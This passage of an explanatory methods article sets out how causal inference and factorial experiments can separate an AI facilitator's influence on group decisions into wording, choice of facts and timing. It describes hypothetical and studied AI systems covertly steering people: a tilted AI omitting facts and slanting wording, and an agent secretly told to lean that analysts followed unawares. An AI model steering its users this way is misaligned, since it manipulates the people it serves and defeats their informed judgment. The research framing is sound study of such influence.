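# Separating how an AI sways a group's decision: by wording, by choice of facts, or by timing

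## Three ways an AI can move a group's decision

Committees, project teams and public forums have begun to use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to summarize what members have said, answer questions and keep discussions moving. An AI in this role usually has no vote, but it can still change the outcome because members decide partly based on what it writes. A person or an AI that guides a discussion without voting is called a facilitator. Researchers have started to measure how much AI facilitators shift decisions, but it is harder to find out whether the wording, the choice of facts or the timing causes the shift. The tools for separating these causes come mostly from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect.

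Research funders already have to take a position on such systems. In *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), the European Research Council forbids its reviewers to read an AI summary in place of the full proposal, even a summary from a model on their own computer. UKRI, the British public research funder, announced in September 2026 that it would explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial that compares an AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions panels made. Such a trial can measure how often the AI and the panels agree, but not how the AI would influence a panel, because those panels reached their decisions without it.

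### The committee and the three channels

Suppose a small foundation has money for one grant. Its five committee members meet in an online chat to choose by majority vote between option A, a tutoring program for schoolchildren, and option B, a mobile dental clinic. An AI with access to both applications posts messages in the chat. One version of the AI is neutral, and the other has instructions to favor A without stating anything false.

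The tilted version can work through wording. In the tutoring program's pilot, 80 of 100 pupils finished and 20 dropped out. A reader can work out either number from the other, but reporting how many finished makes the pilot sound like a success. The *framing channel* is influence through wording, with the facts conveyed and their timing held fixed.

The AI can also sway the decision through the *selection channel*, its choice of which true facts to mention. Both applicants went over budget on an earlier grant. If the AI mentions the clinic's overrun but not the tutoring program's, the committee gets a lopsided picture even though each of the AI's statements is true.

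The *timing channel* is influence through when the same content reaches the group. For example, the AI can post a paragraph on A's strengths in the first minute, before anyone has stated a preference, or just before the vote. According to *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), a benchmark for AI contributions to group chats, the same message can be appropriate at several points in one conversation, so its content does not determine when to send it. The benchmark relies on participants' preferences after the fact, which cannot establish whether a message would have helped in the live chat, because it might have changed the rest of the discussion.

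Real messages usually sway a group in more than one of these ways. Suppose two of five members have spoken, both mildly for A, and the AI posts this summary: "The group is moving toward A, where 80 of 100 pupils finished the pilot. The clinic still has a budget overrun to explain." The wording makes two mild opinions sound like a group trend and the overrun sound like an accusation the clinic must answer. The choice of facts favors A by leaving out its own overrun. The timing matters too, because the other three members haven't yet committed themselves. These effects can't be separated cleanly, since the AI can slant a fact only if it has chosen to mention it.

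Measurements of AI summaries also have trouble separating wording from choice of facts. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models, all small or old by present standards, summarize product reviews and news interviews. To measure framing, they used a classifier to label each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the label changed in 21.86 percent of cases. To measure emphasis, they checked for uneven coverage by comparing each summary with each third of its source. In 5.94 percent of cases, the summary was markedly closer to the opening than to the middle. But if a review opens with praise and ends with complaints, a summary that drops the ending will be more positive even if it keeps the reviewer's own words, so some of the 21.86 percent may well be due to selection. Both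 figures also describe only the texts. Alessa and colleagues assume, based on earlier psychology, that a change in tone sways readers.

The three channels are hard to separate partly because papers use "framing" in different senses. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a paper on AI summaries of financial analysis, cites work that counts selective emphasis and omission as ways of framing the news. Under the definitions above, "framing" covers wording alone, and omission belongs to the selection channel. Anyone who compares percentages from different papers has to check which meaning each one uses.

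### The total effect, and compared with what

Before anyone can divide an effect into channels there has to be an effect to divide. The standard way to define one uses potential outcomes. For each committee, write Y(tilted) = 1 if it would fund A with the tilted AI in the chat and 0 if it would not, and define Y(neutral) in the same way. The AI's effect on that one committee is the difference:

effect on one committee = Y(tilted) − Y(neutral)

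Nobody can observe this difference for a single committee, because it meets once, with one version of the AI, and the outcome under the other version stays unknown. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, follow the statistician Paul Holland in calling this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Researchers can instead estimate an average over many committees. The total effect is the average difference in the decision between the AI as it behaves and a stated comparison, through all channels together.

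The choice of which committees get which version of the AI can badly distort a comparison between them. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) simulates 500 patients and a drug that lowers their outcome by about 0.5 on average. A "perfect" doctor, who can foresee each patient's response, gives the drug only to those it will not harm, and the treated patients end up 2.17 better than the untreated. A "clueless" doctor flips a coin for each patient, and the comparison gives −0.55, close to the true effect. A foundation that switched on the tilted AI only for committees that already favored tutoring would be choosing like the perfect doctor, and it could learn little about the AI from its records. With random assignment, the version a committee receives does not depend on what it was going to do anyway.

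Suppose an experiment randomly assigns 200 such committees, 100 to each version of the AI. Of the committees with the neutral AI, 40 fund A, compared with 60 of those with the tilted AI. The estimated total effect is 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 6 to 34. Claiming that "half the shift came from framing" would attribute ten of those points to wording. In an experiment of this size, a ten-point difference between the two groups would not be distinguishable from chance.

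An AI's effect on a decision is defined relative to a baseline. Suppose that another 100 committees meet with no AI, and 50 fund A. The tilted version adds 10 points compared with no AI and 20 compared with the neutral AI. Both numbers are correct. They differ because the neutral AI helped B in this invented case, perhaps by keeping committees thinking about the clinic through its even-handed summaries.

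Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, compared groups with an AI to groups without one because most groups meet without any facilitator. This is the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to install such a system. Their 138 groups of three had to pick the best of three job candidates, and some of the relevant facts were each known to only one member. Without an AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) agreed on the right candidate. With an AI, 26 of 46 groups (56.5 percent) did, both when it messaged members privately and when it addressed the whole group.

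It shows much less about channels. The AI summarized, nudged quiet members and argued against early favorites, and a single procedure determined both what it wrote and when. After new messages came in, it scored each possible intervention and posted only if the best score passed a threshold. Córdova and colleagues did find changes in the transcripts, such as less repetition of information that everyone already had, but they describe these as a possible explanation and "not causal evidence". A chat without an AI is also a poor baseline for separating the channels, because it has no AI wording or timing to vary. If the comparison is a neutral AI instead, both versions post messages and take up members' attention, so the experimenter can examine how the messages differ.

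"Neutral AI" also needs a precise definition. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, a paper on medical statistics, states that a treatment must have a single well-defined meaning, or else the analysis compares different treatments under one label. An LLM writes new sentences for every committee, so no two committees receive exactly the same messages. The usual solution is to define the treatment as a particular model with particular instructions. The total effect is then an average over the messages the model produces with those instructions, and it may change when the supplier updates the model.

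### Why the committee is the unit

Randomizing members would take fewer resources, but it fails because members talk to each other. In this design, three of the five members see the tilted AI's messages and two see the neutral ones, so each committee serves as its own comparison. But a member with the neutral AI will hear about the clinic's overrun from a colleague who read about it in the tilted version. Statisticians call this interference. As Athey and Imbens point out, each person's outcome can then, in principle, depend on everybody's assignment. With five members and two versions, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, so the AI's effect on a member is no longer a single quantity.

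The remedy is to give everyone on a committee the same version. This assumes that effects may spread within a group but not between groups. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes this assumption, which epidemiologists need because one person's vaccination also protects their neighbors. The assumption is plausible for committees as long as they share no members and do not exchange information.

The choice also determines how much evidence there is. Two hundred committees of five contain a thousand people, but five people who have just discussed and made a joint decision do not provide five independent observations. Athey and Imbens recommend making the analysis of whole clusters the primary one, which here means analyzing committees. A simpler reason to do so in this case is that the committee makes the grant decision as a group, so there are no individual grant decisions to analyze.

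### A shift in real money

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which groups of three online participants helped divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among nine charities. Each group went through three rounds, each covering three of the charities. Members privately entered a split of the round's budget, chatted for five minutes, and then privately entered a split again. Groups whose members' second splits were more similar had more weight in the final payout, which gave members a reason to agree.

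Study 1 compared facilitators built on three different models across 68 groups, with no condition without an AI. In Study 2, each of 225 groups had three rounds in random order: one without a facilitator, one with an AI instructed to summarize, and one with an AI instructed to watch for specific failures such as hasty agreement or a silent member. Both AI facilitators had instructions to be neutral and to introduce no ideas of their own.

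The main outcome was consensus, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Over the five minutes, it rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarizing AI and 26.4 with the failure-watching AI. These differences were not statistically significant. Facilitation had little room to improve consensus, since the median round without a facilitator ended at 100.

The groups did seem to agree on different allocations. The Global Fund for Women's share of the round's budget was 5.5 percentage points lower with the failure-watching AI and 3.8 points lower with the summarizing AI than in unfacilitated discussion (p < 0.001). An evaluation that measured only agreement would have missed this difference.

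Parisi and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because they chose their sample size to detect changes in consensus and did not list steering among their research questions in advance. Nine charities and two facilitators give eighteen comparisons, so at least one is quite likely to be significant at the usual 5 percent level by chance. A p-value below 0.001 would remain significant after correcting for this. The unit of analysis is a bigger concern. The researchers treat the group as the independent unit for consensus, but they do not state which unit they used to test charity shares. If they counted each member separately, and the three members of a group had come to full agreement, the true standard error would be about 1.7 times as large (the square root of three), and a result at exactly p = 0.001 would weaken to about 0.06. The shift is promising, but it needs to be replicated in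 a study where steering is the planned outcome.

Parisi and colleagues offer an explanation for the shift, if it is real. They infer from the transcripts that facilitators repeated and formalized members' outlying proposals, which gave those numbers more prominence or legitimacy. In a sample conversation from Study 1, for example, one member proposed 40 percent for each of two animal charities and 20 percent for an orphans' charity. Another had proposed 50, 50 and 0, adding "I can definitely change". The third gave no figures. Eight seconds after the second member's message, the AI announced a strong preference for the animal charities and set out both splits. It then mentioned the 50/50/0 split in each of its next four messages, and the group adopted that split unanimously.

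All three channels appear in that exchange. The AI kept returning to one proposal and dropped the other (selection). It described a tentative remark as part of a clear group preference (wording). It did so within seconds, before the third member had named a number (timing). Perhaps none of this mattered, since all three members had leaned toward animals from the start. Testing this would require groups in which the AI restates the same proposals in more neutral language, restates all of them equally often, or waits until everyone has named a figure. Neither study had such conditions. A factorial design, which randomizes several features of the AI at once, would provide them. Failing that, a researcher could count the restatements in each transcript and treat the count as a mediator, a step between the AI and the decision, though this would require further assumptions.

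Knowing which channel moved the decision helps the foundation because each one needs a different fix. It can counter framing by having the AI's messages reworded into a standard form, so that "80 finished" always comes with "20 dropped out". It can counter selection by requiring a balanced list that covers the same headings for both applicants, including past overruns. It can counter timing by setting when the AI may speak, for instance only after all five members have written down a first preference. If the tilted AI gains its 20 points mainly by leaving out the tutoring program's overrun, making its wording neutral would leave most of that gain in place.

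The ERC already draws a line of this sort for written reviews. Reviewers may use an AI to polish their language, within confidentiality limits, but may not ask one whether a review misses important points, because deciding what is important is the reviewer's own task. A ban doesn't require knowing which channel the AI acts through, but it also gives up any good the AI would have done. Narrower fixes can lose some of that benefit too. The facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested chose when to speak to suit the conversation, and a rule that fixed its speaking times might remove part of what helped those groups find the right candidate.

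## Randomizing the three channels separately

To find out how much of the tilted AI's effect comes from its wording, an experimenter can build a version that is tilted only in its wording. Doing the same for the other two channels, and for every combination of the three, gives a factorial design with the channels as its factors. The method comes from agricultural research. The statistician Frank Yates set it out in a 1937 manual for the Imperial Bureau of Soil Science, when researchers wanted to know how fertilizers act together as well as individually.

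### Eight versions of one AI

An LLM that writes freely makes it hard to vary one channel at a time. If its instructions change from "be neutral" to "word things in favor of A", it may also mention different facts or post more often, and then wording is no longer the only difference. The simplest solution is to write the messages in advance and have the AI post them unchanged. However, the AI then cannot respond to the conversation, so the results apply less well to one that can.

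Each factor has a neutral and a tilted level. For wording, the neutral text reports that 80 of the 100 pupils in the tutoring pilot finished and 20 dropped out, while the tilted text reports only that 80 of 100 finished. For the choice of facts, the neutral text includes both applicants' budget overruns, and the tilted text includes only the clinic's. For timing, the AI posts either after all five members have written down a first preference (neutral) or in the first minute (tilted).

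Since the AI can slant only the facts it mentions, slanting the whole text would change more sentences in the balanced version than in the one-sided version. To keep the wording change the same in every condition, the experimenter can slant only sentences that appear in both versions, such as the one about the pilot.

Two wordings and two fact sets make four texts, and two posting times make eight conditions, which statisticians call cells. With 800 committees, the experimenter shuffles the list and gives each cell a hundred of them. Suppose the committees then fund A at these (invented) rates:

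| Wording | Facts | Timing | Committees choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | neutral | neutral | 40% |
| tilted | neutral | neutral | 44% |
| neutral | tilted | neutral | 50% |
| neutral | neutral | tilted | 42% |
| tilted | tilted | neutral | 62% |
| tilted | neutral | tilted | 48% |
| neutral | tilted | tilted | 56% |
| tilted | tilted | tilted | 76% |

Tilting all three channels raises A's share from 40 to 76 percent, a total effect of 36 points. The tilted AI in the earlier example raised it by only 20 points, but that AI had general instructions to favor A and may not have used every channel in every committee.

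### What a main effect averages over

Framing has four different effects in this table, one for each setting of the other two channels. When the facts are balanced and the message comes late, tilted wording adds 44 − 40 = 4 points. It adds 62 − 50 = 12 when the facts are one-sided, 48 − 42 = 6 when the message comes early, and 76 − 56 = 20 when both are true. The main effect of framing is the average of the four, (4 + 12 + 6 + 20) / 4 = 10.5 points. The same subtraction works for the other two channels:

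| Channel | Others neutral | One other tilted | Both others tilted | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 4 | 12 (selection), 6 (timing) | 20 | 10.5 |
| Selection | 10 | 18 (framing), 14 (timing) | 28 | 17.5 |
| Timing | 2 | 4 (framing), 6 (selection) | 14 | 6.5 |

The 17.5-point effect of selection is an average over the two wordings and the two posting times, and the 6.5-point effect of timing is an average over the two wordings and the two fact sets. In the rows, posting early does little for A when the message is balanced, which is plausible because the early start has hardly any slant to amplify.

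The framing effect of 10.5 points is an average over the four combinations of facts and timing, none of which shows that effect on its own. The average depends on the experimenter's decision to give half the committees one-sided facts and to send half of them the message early. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines a main effect as a weighted average over the other factors' settings, with weights that need not be equal. Suppose a foundation's AI nearly always gives balanced facts and posts late. The foundation might give the framing effect in that setting a weight of 0.7 and the other three a weight of 0.1 each. The same data would then give an average framing effect of 0.7 × 4 + 0.1 × (12 + 6 + 20) = 6.6 points, about a third smaller than 10.5.

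Political scientists face the same issue in conjoint experiments, where people judge, for example, invented candidates whose age, party and other features vary at random. They usually estimate the effect of one feature, averaged over the joint distribution of the others, according to *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026). This average can completely hide a channel's effect. According to *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022), a narrow confidence interval around zero shows only that a factor's marginal effect is weak, and its total influence may still be strong. If early posting moved the result 8 points toward A when the facts were one-sided and 8 points away from A when they were balanced, timing would have a main effect of zero but would still change the outcome in many committees.

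### Interactions, and what counts as one

An interaction is how much the effect of one factor changes with the setting of another. Averaged over the two posting times, tilted wording adds 5 points when the facts are balanced and 16 when they are one-sided, so the interaction between framing and selection is 11 points. The interaction between selection and timing is 7 points, and the one between framing and timing is 5.

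The three-way interaction is the change in a two-way interaction when the third factor changes. Framing and selection reinforce each other by 12 − 4 = 8 points when the message comes late and by 20 − 6 = 14 when it comes early, a difference of 6. The three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction, together with the overall average, contain the same information as the eight cell averages. *Causal inference from 2ᵏ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2012) describes such designs in terms of potential outcomes. Each committee has eight potential outcomes, one for each cell, and the experiment reveals one of them.

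Researchers define "interaction" in different ways. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) lists several measures, including Egami and Imai's average marginal interaction effect, which is the effect of changing two factors together minus the sum of their separate marginal effects. In the committee table, tilting both wording and facts raises A from 41 to 69 percent, averaged over timing. This 28-point rise equals the sum of the two main effects, 10.5 and 17.5, so the Egami–Imai measure is zero for this comparison, even though tilting the wording raises A three times as much with one-sided facts as with balanced ones.

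Both calculations are right. Each main effect includes half of the two-way interaction, because the other channel was tilted in half the committees used to estimate it. This is also why the three main effects add up to 34.5 points, close to the total of 36. The small difference is therefore not evidence that the total can be divided neatly among the channels.

Whether two channels interact can also depend on the scale. Analysts of yes/no outcomes often use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. Suppose that each of two channels adds exactly 1 to the log-odds, starting from 50 percent. Either channel alone brings A to 73 percent, and both together bring it to 88 percent. The channels do not interact on the log-odds scale, but in percentage points the first adds 23 and the second adds only 15 more. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional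 Treatments* (2022) fits its model on the log-odds scale but defines the effects as differences in probability, which are easier to interpret. In the committee table, framing and selection reinforce each other on both scales.

### How many committees it takes

In a factorial design, every committee contributes data to all three estimates. The estimate of framing's main effect compares the N/2 committees that saw tilted wording with the N/2 that saw neutral wording. Regrouping the same N committees by facts and by timing gives the other two estimates. Three separate experiments of equal precision would need 3N committees in total.

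For a yes/no outcome near 50 percent, each committee's result has a variance of 0.25. The standard error of a main effect, the typical size of its chance error, is therefore

√(0.25/(N/2) + 0.25/(N/2)) = 1/√N

A two-way interaction is the difference between two such comparisons, each made within half of the committees. Halving the sample multiplies the standard error by √2, and taking a difference multiplies it by √2 again, which gives 2/√N. The three-way interaction is the difference between two two-way interactions, each estimated within half of the committees, so its standard error doubles again to 4/√N.

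Experimenters usually aim for 80 percent power, meaning that if the effect is real, four out of five such experiments would find it statistically significant. At the usual 5 percent threshold this requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. For framing's 10.5 points, N has to be about (2.8/0.105)², or 710 committees. That is 3,550 people. The other effects in the table need these numbers:

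| Effect | Size in points | Standard error | Committees needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 17.5 | 1/√N | 260 |
| Framing | 10.5 | 1/√N | 710 |
| Timing | 6.5 | 1/√N | 1,860 |
| Framing × selection | 11 | 2/√N | 2,600 |
| Selection × timing | 7 | 2/√N | 6,400 |
| Framing × timing | 5 | 2/√N | 12,600 |
| All three | 6 | 4/√N | 34,900 |

Recent studies of AI facilitators are far smaller. With the 138 groups that Córdova and colleagues recruited, each cell would have about 17 groups, and the standard error for a main effect would be 8.5 points. A channel's main effect would have to be about 24 points to be detected with 80 percent power, which is as much as those groups gained from having an AI at all. With the 225 groups in the second study by Parisi and colleagues, the threshold would fall to 19 points. A study of that size might well detect the effect of selection in the invented table,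 but it would miss the effect of framing about two times in three.

Running several rounds with each group makes the estimates much more precise. With three rounds each, those 225 groups made 675 decisions. If the experimenter drew a new cell at random for every round, the standard error of a main effect would be about 1/√675, or 3.8 points, nearly as small as with 710 separate committees. Comparing a group with itself also removes some of the noise from lasting differences between groups. But this works only if one round does not affect the next. Members who discover in round one that the AI left out an overrun may distrust it in round two, even when the second message is balanced. Each round also needs a new pair of applicants, since a committee can't decide the same grant twice.

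Measuring the interactions would require too many groups in any case. Even with three rounds per group, the largest interaction in the table, framing-by-selection, would require more than 860 groups.

### The temptation to leave the interactions out

Because interactions take such large samples to estimate, many researchers analyze a factorial experiment as though there were none. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, call this the "short" model, and call the model that includes every interaction the "long" model. Of 27 factorial experiments published in the top five economics journals between 2007 and 2017, 19 used the short model. When Muralidharan and colleagues included the interactions, more than half of the published results were no longer statistically significant.

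The two models estimate different effects. In the long model as economists usually set it up, the coefficient for framing is the effect of tilted wording when the other channels are neutral, which is 4 points in the committee table. It is estimated from only two of the eight cells, so its standard error is 2/√N, and detecting it would take about 19,600 committees. In the short model, the coefficient is the main effect, 10.5 points, and 710 committees are enough. The short model needs fewer committees mostly because it estimates a different and larger quantity.

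Muralidharan and colleagues treat "business as usual" as the relevant comparison, because a government wants to know what a program adds to current conditions. A foundation whose AI is otherwise neutral is in the same position. If it takes 10.5 points as the harm that slanted wording would do, it overstates the harm by a factor of more than two and a half. If its AI is already slanted in wording, facts and timing, 10.5 points understates the effect of wording, because switching to neutral wording would remove 20 points.

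Reporting main effects is fine if they are labeled as main effects, but leaving out the interactions has no advantage for this purpose. When all eight cells are the same size and the analyst codes neutral levels as −1 and tilted levels as +1, a model with every interaction gives the same main effects as one without interactions, with essentially the same precision.

Testing the interactions first and dropping those that are not significant fails most of the time with 710 committees, although it looks more cautious. The framing-by-selection interaction has a standard error of 7.5 points, so a true interaction of 11 points would be significant in only about 31 percent of experiments, and the analyst would drop it in the rest. The experiments that do find it overestimate it. An estimate must be at least 14.7 points to be significant, so every significant estimate is at least a third too large,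 and their average is about 19.5 points. Muralidharan and colleagues give the same warning about using factorial designs to explore whether interactions matter. Some methods use the data to choose which effects to keep and then allow for that choice. *Forward selection and post-selection inference in factorial designs* (Shi, 2024) treats separately the case where the procedure picks the wrong effects. These methods are most useful with many factors. With three, an analyst can report all seven effects, with wide intervals for those about which little is known.

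Muralidharan and colleagues also suggest leaving the interaction cells empty when the effects of the individual treatments are the main interest. The committees would then need four conditions, a neutral AI and three versions with one tilted channel each. This design gives more precise estimates than the long model without biasing the comparison with a neutral AI. It suits a foundation that only wants to know whether slanted wording in an otherwise neutral AI is dangerous. But it can't explain the effect of the fully tilted AI, because it never tests the three tilts together. Together they add 36 points, while the single tilts add 4, 10 and 2, or 16 in total.

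### The closest experiment so far

No published experiment on human groups appears to vary wording, choice of facts and timing independently. In the studies by Parisi and colleagues and by Córdova and colleagues, all three could change at once.

The study closest in structure is a trial on individuals that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to use an AI coding agent, Claude Code, to analyze data about a fictional farming cooperative whose board had to decide whether to roll out a paid advisory program or discontinue it. Along the way, each analyst faced four judgment calls, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four: whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two statistical methods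 to use, whether to assess the enrolled farms or the full membership, and whether to weight by farm or by production. The fifth call was the recommendation to the board.

A separate coin flip decided which option the agent would lean toward for each analyst on each call. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that side honestly. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent was told not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that side. Five coin flips allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so with 50 people most combinations had at most two analysts. Herdağdelen and colleagues could still estimate the effect of each lean because each flip split the whole sample roughly in half, as each factor does in the committee experiment.

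On the four analytical calls, the analysts went with the agent's lean 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The paper also reports this as a 72-point difference (86 − 14) between the share choosing an option when the agent leaned toward it and the share choosing it when the agent leaned the other way. Because this compares two opposite leans, each would account for 36 points relative to a neutral agent if their effects were equally strong.

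The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a weaker effect. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), reports that 54 percent of analysts recommended the rollout when the agent favored it and 36 percent when the agent opposed it. The paper estimates the effect at 17 points, with p = 0.069, which misses the usual threshold but is still weak evidence for an effect. Missing the threshold is not evidence that the lean had no effect, because a simple comparison among 50 people has a standard error of about 14 points by the formula above, so a true effect of 17 points would usually go undetected.

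The earlier calls probably also left less to decide in the last one. The board wanted to know whether the program raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, and each analytical choice could move the estimate by several points. Once an analyst had an estimate, the recommendation mostly followed from it. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four analytical calls predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Similarly, an AI could persuade a grants committee early on to compare the applicants by cost per person served, which may settle the vote before anyone argues for A or B. An experiment that randomized only the AI's closing message would then find a small effect.

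The trial randomized the agent's lean, though, which combines all three channels. An agent that favored one option gave the arguments for it, put them in its own words and chose when to bring them up. Herdağdelen and colleagues trace its influence to "making the case for only one option", and Cornelißen adds that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. This suggests that the agent swayed analysts through its choice of facts. But in 77 percent of decisions the agent also stated its side before the analyst had taken a position, so timing may have contributed as much. Separating the two effects would require randomly assigning some analysts an agent that gives both sides' arguments, or one that waits until the analyst has taken a position.

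In 38 cases, an analyst had already stated a preference when the agent spoke. These analysts switched 60 percent of the time if the agent disagreed with them and 6 percent of the time if it agreed. The 60 percent is well below the overall agreement rate of 86 percent. Because the analysts chose when to speak, and the coin decided only which side the agent took, there are two equally plausible explanations for the gap. Speaking first might protect people from being swayed, or analysts who speak first might know or care more about that particular choice.

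The trial was also limited to one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The analysts worked alone, so the trial did not test what happens when one committee member notices a gap in the AI's account and tells the other four.

Interviews would be much cheaper than running 710 committees, but people who leave the AI out when they explain their choices are unlikely to be able to report whether its wording or its timing swayed them. After the task, only 15 percent of the analysts mentioned the agent in any answer, though 77 percent repeated its talking points when they justified their choices. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that six participants guessed that the study was about AI influence,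 but none suspected that the agent's views had come from a coin toss.

The second concerns the neutral version. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs, according to Cornelißen. An AI can therefore favor one side fairly consistently without being told to, and an experimenter who used it for the "neutral" cells would be comparing one lean with another. One check is to swap the two applicants' names in the files and see whether the AI's supposedly neutral summary still favors the same name.

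## Changing the wording while holding the facts fixed

The factorial experiment works only if an experimenter can change the AI's wording without changing the facts it gives the committee. Only some kinds of framing allow this.

Druckman (2001) gives standard examples. In one, people choose between policies against a disease that threatens 600 people. A policy that saves 200 of them leaves 400 to die, yet people choose it more often when they read about the lives saved. This is *equivalence framing*, in which either description follows from the other. In another, people's opinion of a Ku Klux Klan rally depends on whether they read about it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. This is *emphasis framing*, which draws attention to one side of an issue. *Framing Theory* quotes the political scientists Chong and Druckman, who write that such frames present "qualitatively different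 yet potentially relevant considerations".

Only equivalence framing comes close to a pure change of wording. If the AI presents the tutoring program as a matter of education, it will naturally mention test scores, and if it presents it as a matter of cost, it will mention the price per pupil. The two committees then see different facts, and any difference in their votes combines the effects of framing and selection. This limits what the grants committee can learn from earlier research, because almost none of the large political science literature on framing tests equivalent descriptions of actual problems and policies, according to Sahn, Stoker and Lerman.

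### An experiment on AI search summaries

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each topic had twelve results in random order, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. About a fifth of participants saw only these results. The others also saw an AI summary of about 100 words, which emphasized either the benefits or the harms and appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

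Participants then rated their attitude on six-point scales, such as one from harmful to beneficial. Compared with no summary, the benefit summaries raised the average by 0.375 points and the harm summaries lowered it by 0.398, each about a quarter of a standard deviation. The harm summaries also moved people's intentions and policy views by about a third of a point, while the benefit summaries had no statistically significant effect on either. Placement mattered less, with a harm summary lowering attitudes by 0.255 points more at the top than in the middle. The difference for benefit summaries (0.145) was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues preregistered the experiment but later made small changes to the statistical tests.

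The "benefit-framed" and "harm-framed" summaries list different facts. The benefit summary for raw milk mentions a lower risk of childhood asthma and bacteria that help people digest lactose. The harm summary mentions E. coli, kidney failure, paralysis and bird flu. Both discuss pasteurization, but the benefit summary says it reduces nutrients and the harm summary says it preserves them.

The experiment measured emphasis framing, and most of the shift probably came through the selection channel. Everything in the summaries was also in the search results, which the control group saw too. The summaries changed only which claims people read twice, and in a more prominent place. The grants committee is in a similar position, because its members have both applications and the AI decides which parts to repeat.

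A test of wording alone could have used the same material. The benefit summary for fluoridation states that schoolchildren in fluoridated areas have 2.25 fewer decayed teeth on average. An equivalent version would state that schoolchildren in areas without fluoridation have 2.25 more.

### Writing two versions of the same facts

To change only the wording, the experimenter starts with a fixed list of facts. For the tutoring pilot, the list might be that 100 pupils started, 80 finished and the other 20 dropped out. The third fact is needed because "80 of 100 finished" doesn't show whether the other 20 dropped out or are still enrolled. A language model then writes two versions of a message from the list, with instructions to keep the facts in order and not add or omit any.

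The texts in the factorial design do not quite meet this standard. The neutral text gave both numbers and the tilted text gave only the 80, so a member who didn't do the subtraction learned one fewer fact. A stricter pair would be "80 of the 100 pupils stayed to the end" and "20 of the 100 pupils left before the end". But these slant in opposite directions, so comparing them measures the difference between the two slants' effects, not the effect of slanting a neutral text.

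Next, coders check the texts without knowing which version they have or what the experiment is about. They read one text at a time and mark each proposition as stated, implied or absent. They also write down any claim not on the list, because a rewording can easily add one. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) collected 2,400 judgments of claims in their original wording and in several others, including an emotional one and one labeled "consensus". Acceptance of false claims varied with the wording (p = 0.038), while for true claims the variation was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). But if a consensus version states that most experts agree, it adds new information, and a coder should flag it. The neutral version needs the same check, because models often change the tone of a text without being asked, as Alessa and colleagues found with summaries.

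The two versions should also match in length, formality and confidence, since members may trust a message more if it sounds confident. They should be equally fluent. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) includes a three-point scale for this, from barely usable text to text that reads as if a person wrote it.

An experimenter can match how warmly the AI addresses the members in both versions, but has to let its tone about the tutoring program vary. Favorable wording is more positive by nature, so if both versions were equally positive about the program, there would be little framing left to test. Similarly, the political scientists Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, advise researchers not to adjust for the tone of a negative campaign advertisement, because the tone is part of what makes it negative.

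In the 2025 paper *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues used a language model to vary one feature of a persuasive message at a time. Their two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 participants, covered immigration and teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the participant's background, a six-turn conversation, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out the participant's own reasons to change. Control groups got a message or a conversation about board games.

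Attitudes generally moved 2.5 to 4 percentage points toward the AI's side, although the motivational interview had no clear effect on attitudes to immigration. Neither tailoring nor conversation did detectably better than the generic message, and the experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points.

These features are not framing, but Argyle and colleagues also had to show that the arguments stayed the same while the presentation changed. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found that the texts clustered by condition. Then they had a model summarize each text's core argument in one sentence. The embeddings of these sentences overlapped strongly across conditions, which they took as evidence that the content was largely the same.

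This check is too coarse for the committee experiment. The sentences overlapped even for the motivational interview, in which GPT-4 had instructions not to introduce new arguments. If the check can't distinguish giving arguments from asking for them, it would probably also miss one omitted budget overrun. Coding the texts proposition by proposition takes more work, but it would catch the omission.

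### When another feature of the text has the effect

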